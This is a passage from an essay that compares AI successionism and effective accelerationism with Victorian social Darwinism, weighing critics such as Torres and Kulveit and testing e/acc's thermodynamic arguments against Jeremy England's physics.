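Critics of these views rarely use the words "social Darwinism". An anonymous commenter below Slashdot's extracts called the attitude "just a variation of Social Darwinism", but was accusing billionaires of planning to let everyone else starve and then say that AI had won fairly. The essay *AI maximalists and the danger of social Darwinism* applies the term to the slogan "Embrace AI or be left behind". Both uses concern people losing to other people. No named critic seems to have applied the term to Sutton, Page or Faggella. Price comes close when he says that the cheerful apocalyptics' larger judgement is a version of "might makes right".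 That fairly describes Page's reported view but not Faggella's.

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) prefers the label "digital eugenics". Torres writes that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted certain groups within humanity to dominate the rest, while some technologists now want to create a new species to take over. According to Torres, these technologists "want to do away with biology altogether", either by uploading human minds to computers or building AIs that replace humans.

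"Eugenics" fits better than "social Darwinism" in one respect, because Sutton's age of design involves deliberate steering, as eugenics did. But none of the leading successionists proposes to control who has children. The nearest thing is a remark Torres quotes from Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who says he meets AI workers who believe that having human babies is "fundamentally unethical". Lanier does not name them, and deciding not to have children does not stop anyone else from having them.

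In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, published in October, Torres (2026) also objected to the word "successionism", which Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström had both written about. Torres thinks the word hides a wider "pro-extinctionism" in Silicon Valley. Many people there oppose replacement by separate AIs but would like to merge with machines or upload themselves, and so become the successors. Some of them hope ordinary humans would survive alongside them, which Torres calls the coexistence view and finds totally implausible, because such beings would have no reason to keep humans who were useless to them and used up resources.

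This may well be a good prediction, but it is little evidence of what anyone wants. Torres's examples of pro-extinctionists include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, although Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that humanity should die out. Someone who hopes for coexistence and wrongly expects it to last has misjudged the competition without approving of its result. The term "pro-extinctionist" is much more accurate for the researcher in New York who cheerfully said it would be all right if humans did not survive.

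In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) asks why such ideas appeal to the people who build AI. Most of them know the argument that humans might lose control of much more powerful minds, yet they work to build them. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. A belief that makes replacement noble or inevitable relieves the discomfort, so Kulveit expects it to spread among AI developers whether or not it is true. Kulveit also sees echoes of Italian Futurism and fascism in some of this writing, with its celebration of "the strong replacing the weak".

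One commenter replied that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar essay about belief in AI risk. Kulveit accepted that more than one example would have been better. The essay's main account cannot refute successionism because it sets aside whether the view is true, though an appendix lists some counter-arguments. It does give a reason not to be impressed by how many AI researchers hold the view. Kulveit's explanation is itself evolutionary, since ideas vary, people copy them, and the ones that comfort people spread. But it doesn't treat the fittest ideas as superior, because its main point is that they may be false.

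### Does inevitability do any moral work?

If Sutton's four premises are true, people cannot prevent succession. That would not show that succession is good, because of the is-ought gap, and Sutton does not claim that it would. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who thinks that nobody can now stop superintelligence and that it will leave humans permanently disempowered. He seems to accept Sutton's conclusion without welcoming it, telling Teslo, "It's not my preferred outcome."

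The claim that succession is inevitable supports non-interference less directly. If nothing can stop succession, resistance is pointless and people can only choose how to feel about it, so they may as well welcome it. Sutton can therefore come close to the non-interference claim without saying that winners deserve to win. According to Rifat, he proposed in Toronto that humans should not resist the rise of AI.

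The term "succession" is too broad. Sutton's conclusion allows for augmented humans as well as AIs, and for bad outcomes as well as good ones. Even if some kind of succession is certain, people might still be able to influence which kind occurs and when, just as medicine is worthwhile even though every patient eventually dies. Kulveit complains of a similar shift, from the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable to the claim that whatever form arrives if nobody prevents it will be good. Believing that succession is inevitable can also make it more likely, since people who are convinced that nobody will cooperate are unlikely to try.

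### Machines against everyone

Spencer set the prudent against the reckless and "superior" peoples against "inferior" ones, whereas successionists set machines against all of humanity. The difference matters because social Darwinism did much of its harm by giving some people a reason to disregard others, and Sutton's argument does not single out any group of people for contempt.

But a doctrine that would let everyone die is hardly better than one that would let the poor die. The old ranking of people can also return. A biologist at the New York gathering, who wanted humans to merge with AI, told Samuel that only a select group would make it to the next evolutionary stage. Sutton's augmented humans raise the same worry, since somebody would have to pay for the augmentation. Spencer also had an easier case to make in one respect. He expected the hardship to benefit future humans, who would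 certainly be able to enjoy their happiness, whereas nobody knows whether an AI can enjoy anything.

Successionists reply that preferring humans is itself a prejudice. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, according to a *Business Insider* report quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". (He may have moved since. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk calls spreading superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's main software, and many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans.)

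Page's accusation draws on an argument from the animal welfare movement. The philosopher Peter Singer and others argue that pain matters equally whoever feels it, so discounting it because of the sufferer's species is like discounting it because of the sufferer's race. If they are right, it should not matter whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

Samuel answers that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". But a racist could say the same about his own race. A better answer grants that a conscious AI's interests would count as much as a person's. Equal consideration would then forbid the AI to wipe out people, just as it would forbid people to torture the AI. Humans who refuse to be replaced are asking to go on living, which is not a privilege over anyone. Faggella has described the successor he wants as "above man as man is above rodents", but opponents of speciesism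 deny that being cleverer than a rodent entitles anyone to disregard its interests. By the same reasoning, being cleverer than a human would not entitle an AI to take humanity's place.

A successionist needs a further premise to get from equal consideration to replacement, namely that what matters is the total amount of good experience in the universe, no matter who has it. Some philosophers believe this, but the premise is hard to confine to machines. If better minds would make up for the loss of existing ones, then happier or cleverer humans would make up for the loss of less happy or less clever ones, which is close to what Spencer thought about the Victorian poor.

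## Leaving competition alone: effective accelerationism

Sutton mostly asks people to accept what he thinks is coming, while the founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want people to speed it up and think physics supports doing so.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022, when a user calling himself Beff Jezos posted the words "Introducing effective accelerationism", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and who runs Extropic, a company developing chips for AI. Verdon had met his main collaborator, known only as Bayeslord, in Twitter's live audio chats. According to the transcript in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), their group "bonded" over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways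 of doing good and includes many people who want to slow AI down. The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on "effective altruism". "Accelerationism" comes from the philosopher Nick Land, whom the founders credit with viewing capitalism as a form of intelligence.

### From thermodynamics to free markets

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the argument in a list of hastily written points. It relies on two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in petrol. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. A system dissipates energy when it turns free energy into waste heat, which increases entropy. The argument then runs as follows:

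1. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to entropy.
2. Living things are good at this, and more copies of them do it faster, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence helps living things find more energy.
4. States and companies are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Markets direct resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
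5. People should help the process accelerate, and so follow the "will of the universe".

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* uses a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher to argue that governments should not interfere. Using fitness itself as the trait in the Price equation gives a version of this theorem, Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄. Average fitness therefore rises fastest when individuals differ most in fitness. Verdon and Bayeslord infer that regulation slows progress because it suppresses variety.

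But Fisher's theorem is about fitness, not welfare. In the imaginary market with 1% rule-breaking agents, average growth climbs from 10.1% a round towards 20% as the rule-breakers take over, as the theorem predicts. Selection also reduces variety. Once nearly every agent breaks the rules, nearly all grow at the same rate, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. Anyone who wants to preserve variety therefore has a reason to support some regulation, such as laws against monopoly.

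### What Jeremy England's physics shows

Verdon and Bayeslord cite the physicist Jeremy England for the claim that the universe favours dissipation. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) derived a lower bound on the heat that anything must give off when it copies itself. In its simplest form the bound is Δs ≥ ln(g/δ), where Δs is the entropy produced by one act of copying, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which it reverts to its original ingredients. Something that copies itself a thousand times faster than it reverts must produce at least ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 units of entropy per copy. This is only a minimum, and producing more entropy does not by itself make a replicator copy itself faster.

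The minimum may not apply to living things. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) extends the bound to a population of n replicators, where it becomes σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n, with σ the entropy produced in making one replicator from its ingredients. The right-hand side grows without limit as n increases, but making one more bacterium produces only a finite amount of entropy. So no replicator can both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates. Dead bacteria decay into substances other than the sugar they ate, and Kolchinsky finds no universal relationship between that decay and the entropy of replication.

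England's later and more speculative idea is "dissipative adaptation". Nautilus' *How Do You Say “Life” in Physics?* (2016) explains it with an analogy. Someone who hops over a fence on a pogo stick can hop back, but someone who burns all the fuel in a jet pack to get over is stuck on the far side. Similarly, a group of atoms that dissipates energy while rearranging is less likely to return to its old shape. Over time, matter driven by an outside energy source may end up in shapes that resulted from absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy.

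It need not keep dissipating more, however. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated twenty particles that formed and broke springy bonds while an outside force shook one of them. When stretched bonds were less likely to break, the particles arranged themselves to resonate with the shaking and absorbed more energy. The researchers then made stretched bonds more likely to break. The resonant structures shattered, and what remained dissipated less energy than an unshaken arrangement. England had warned in 2015 that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

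A reader quotes that warning in a comment on *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay that checks e/acc's use of England's work. The essay points out that the theory describes systems with an outside source of usable energy, as the Earth has in the Sun. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no such source, so the theory can't show what the universe tends towards. The theory doesn't settle much about planets either, since Mercury receives and dissipates about as much sunlight as the Earth does and has no life.

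### Should anyone help a wildfire?

Even if England's theory showed that the universe favours dissipation, it would not follow that people should promote dissipation, because of the is-ought gap. To be valid, the argument needs the further premise that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards.

A wildfire is a good test of the premise that people ought to promote energy dissipation. It turns the chemical energy stored in trees into heat within hours, and its embers start new fires, which is a kind of reproduction. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) puts flames in the same class of energy-dissipating structures as stars and lightning, and examines what distinguishes living things from them. On that premise, people should apparently let the fire burn. A defender of e/acc could reply that a town will dissipate far more energy over the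 centuries than a fire does in an afternoon. That may be true, but people put out fires to protect whoever lives nearby, and they would still do so if burnt towns were shown to dissipate more.

Black holes are an even bigger problem for the premise. The LessWrong essay calculates that throwing a bacterial colony's food into a black hole would create vastly more entropy than letting the bacteria eat it.

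Verdon and Bayeslord could answer that they care what the energy is used for. They start with matter that turns free energy into entropy, but when they describe the will of the universe, they write about civilisations converting free energy "to utility". A wildfire, for example, produces a lot of entropy but hardly any utility. Thermodynamics has no quantity called utility, so this value must have come from outside it.

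Perhaps it comes from consciousness. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would have lower value. Many people would accept this as a moral premise, and by that premise the wildfire is bad. The physics is then needed only to predict that faster development will lead to more consciousness, and it gives that prediction little support. Verdon and Bayeslord assert that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage, but don't explain why.

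Some supporters apparently argue that resistance is futile. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a critic complains that when people raise the naturalistic fallacy, e/acc's defenders reply that anyone who fights the universe will lose. This resembles Sutton's argument from inevitability, but it suits e/acc even less, because there is little need for a movement to defend a process nobody can stop. If people can slow the process down, they have a choice and need a reason to choose speed.

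### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) names Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his own creed. He calls the market "an exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system" and says that technology and markets subject ideas to natural selection, so that the best ones win. He writes, "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution."

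That sentence is the closest he comes to Spencer, and it is a bad argument, because evolution also produces harmful things such as tapeworms. But Andreessen's case for markets does not depend on it. He argues that prices carry information no central planner has, that buyers and sellers trade only when both expect to gain, and that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, a figure he takes from the economist William Nordhaus. The losers in this competition are ideas and companies. He rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into zoo animals, but he sees no conflict between profits and "a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable", and expects markets to pay for that system.

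Andreessen doesn't want machines to replace people either. He says "All the machines work for us" and hopes for a population of 50 billion or more. But Verdon calls himself a post-humanist, and the founding notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Andreessen also denies that AI will leave people without work. He appeals to the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. The principle implies that there will be something worth paying people to do, but not that the pay will cover their food. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but for most owners that work was no longer worth the cost of feed.

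He is much harsher on regulation. He lists the precautionary principle among his enemies, and "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against technology. He says that slowing AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented, and calls such deaths a form of murder. This argument leaves out the people who might die because AI was developed too quickly, so it works only if the danger from AI is small.

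### Spencer's argument with new physics

Like Spencer, e/acc's founders try to derive progress from physics. Spencer started from the persistence of force and they start from free energy, but both try to use a law about matter to explain the rise of industrial society and to justify a small state. However, laws this general fit almost any policy. Verdon and Bayeslord count states among their meta-organisms, so a government that regulates AI is as much a product of the universe as a company that builds it, and a regulator that prevented a nuclear war would also keep a great deal of energy flowing through civilisation.

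E/acc's supporters want the state to stand aside for different reasons than Spencer, who argued partly from the supposed benefits of hardship. They expect growth to make everyone better off, and nothing in the founding notes or the manifesto calls for letting the poor perish. They may be wrong about the effects of growth, particularly on people whose jobs AI takes over, but that mistake would differ from believing that the deaths of the poor do good.

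The founders do treat the human species more coldly. They argue that higher intelligence would never have emerged if every ancestral species had feared its evolutionary offshoots. That brings them close to the successionists, though humans, unlike ancestral apes, can still have a say in what succeeds them.

### The critics

E/acc's best-known critics mostly accuse it of things other than social Darwinism. Mike Brock, a former technology executive, argues in his Techdirt article *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* that its followers treat technology as a destiny people must accept, and dismiss anyone who objects as a "decel". He sees in it "a fascist disposition wrapped in techno-futurism". The complaint about destiny is fair to the founding notes. But as evidence against Andreessen, Brock quotes three sentences that are not in the manifesto, including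 one that calls markets the "proper determinant" of which technologies people build. "Authoritarianism" is also a strange word for people who object to central control, though Brock worries that a few technology companies would end up deciding for everyone else.

In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres accuses Verdon of inferring what ought to be from what is, and of presenting England's speculative theory as settled science. Both objections are right. Torres also regards e/acc and the effective altruists who worry about the far future as closely related, since both want a vast civilisation spread across the stars. They disagree mainly about danger. Truthdig quotes Verdon as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero".

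In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the writer Molly White thinks that the physics is there to impress technologists and that the ideas are a "thin philosophical veneer" over greed. Andreessen invests in technology companies and Verdon sells hardware, so both stand to gain from light regulation, but that doesn't show their arguments are wrong.

Neither Brock nor White uses the term "social Darwinism". This is a little surprising, because Andreessen fits the popular picture of a social Darwinist tycoon better than most industrialists of Spencer's day did.

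### The case without evolution

Many of e/acc's supporters would say that all this attention to entropy misses the point. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, protested that the movement is about "creating as much human abundance as possible", in a post quoted in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). A commenter in *What is up with e/acc* describes most followers as apolitical people who expect technology to make lives longer and better, and who regard a ban on AI much as they would a ban on penicillin. (Another replies that many of them are openly interested in AI as humanity's successor.)

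This is the best defence of e/acc. Few people would deny its moral premise that long and prosperous lives are good. One can add that officials know too little to steer a complex economy, and that whoever controls a powerful technology may abuse it. Verdon and Bayeslord make versions of both points in the founding notes, where they warn that errors and corruption at the top of a hierarchy damage everything below. Even a creationist could accept this case, because it doesn't depend on evolution. It could still fail if AI is more dangerous than Verdon and Bayeslord think, or if competition ends in the monopoly that Hendrycks expects from unregulated markets.

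Verdon has lately put more emphasis on power. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast that Andreessen's firm posted in April, he debated Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin favours "defensive acceleration" and fears that a single company or state could control the most advanced AI. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon argued that broad, competitive technological progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. He has not abandoned the physics, since the episode notes from a16z crypto list chapters on thermodynamics and entropy. But economists and historians can test his claim about power. Cheap personal computers did give many more people access to computing, while Google came to dominate internet search, which was also open to competition.
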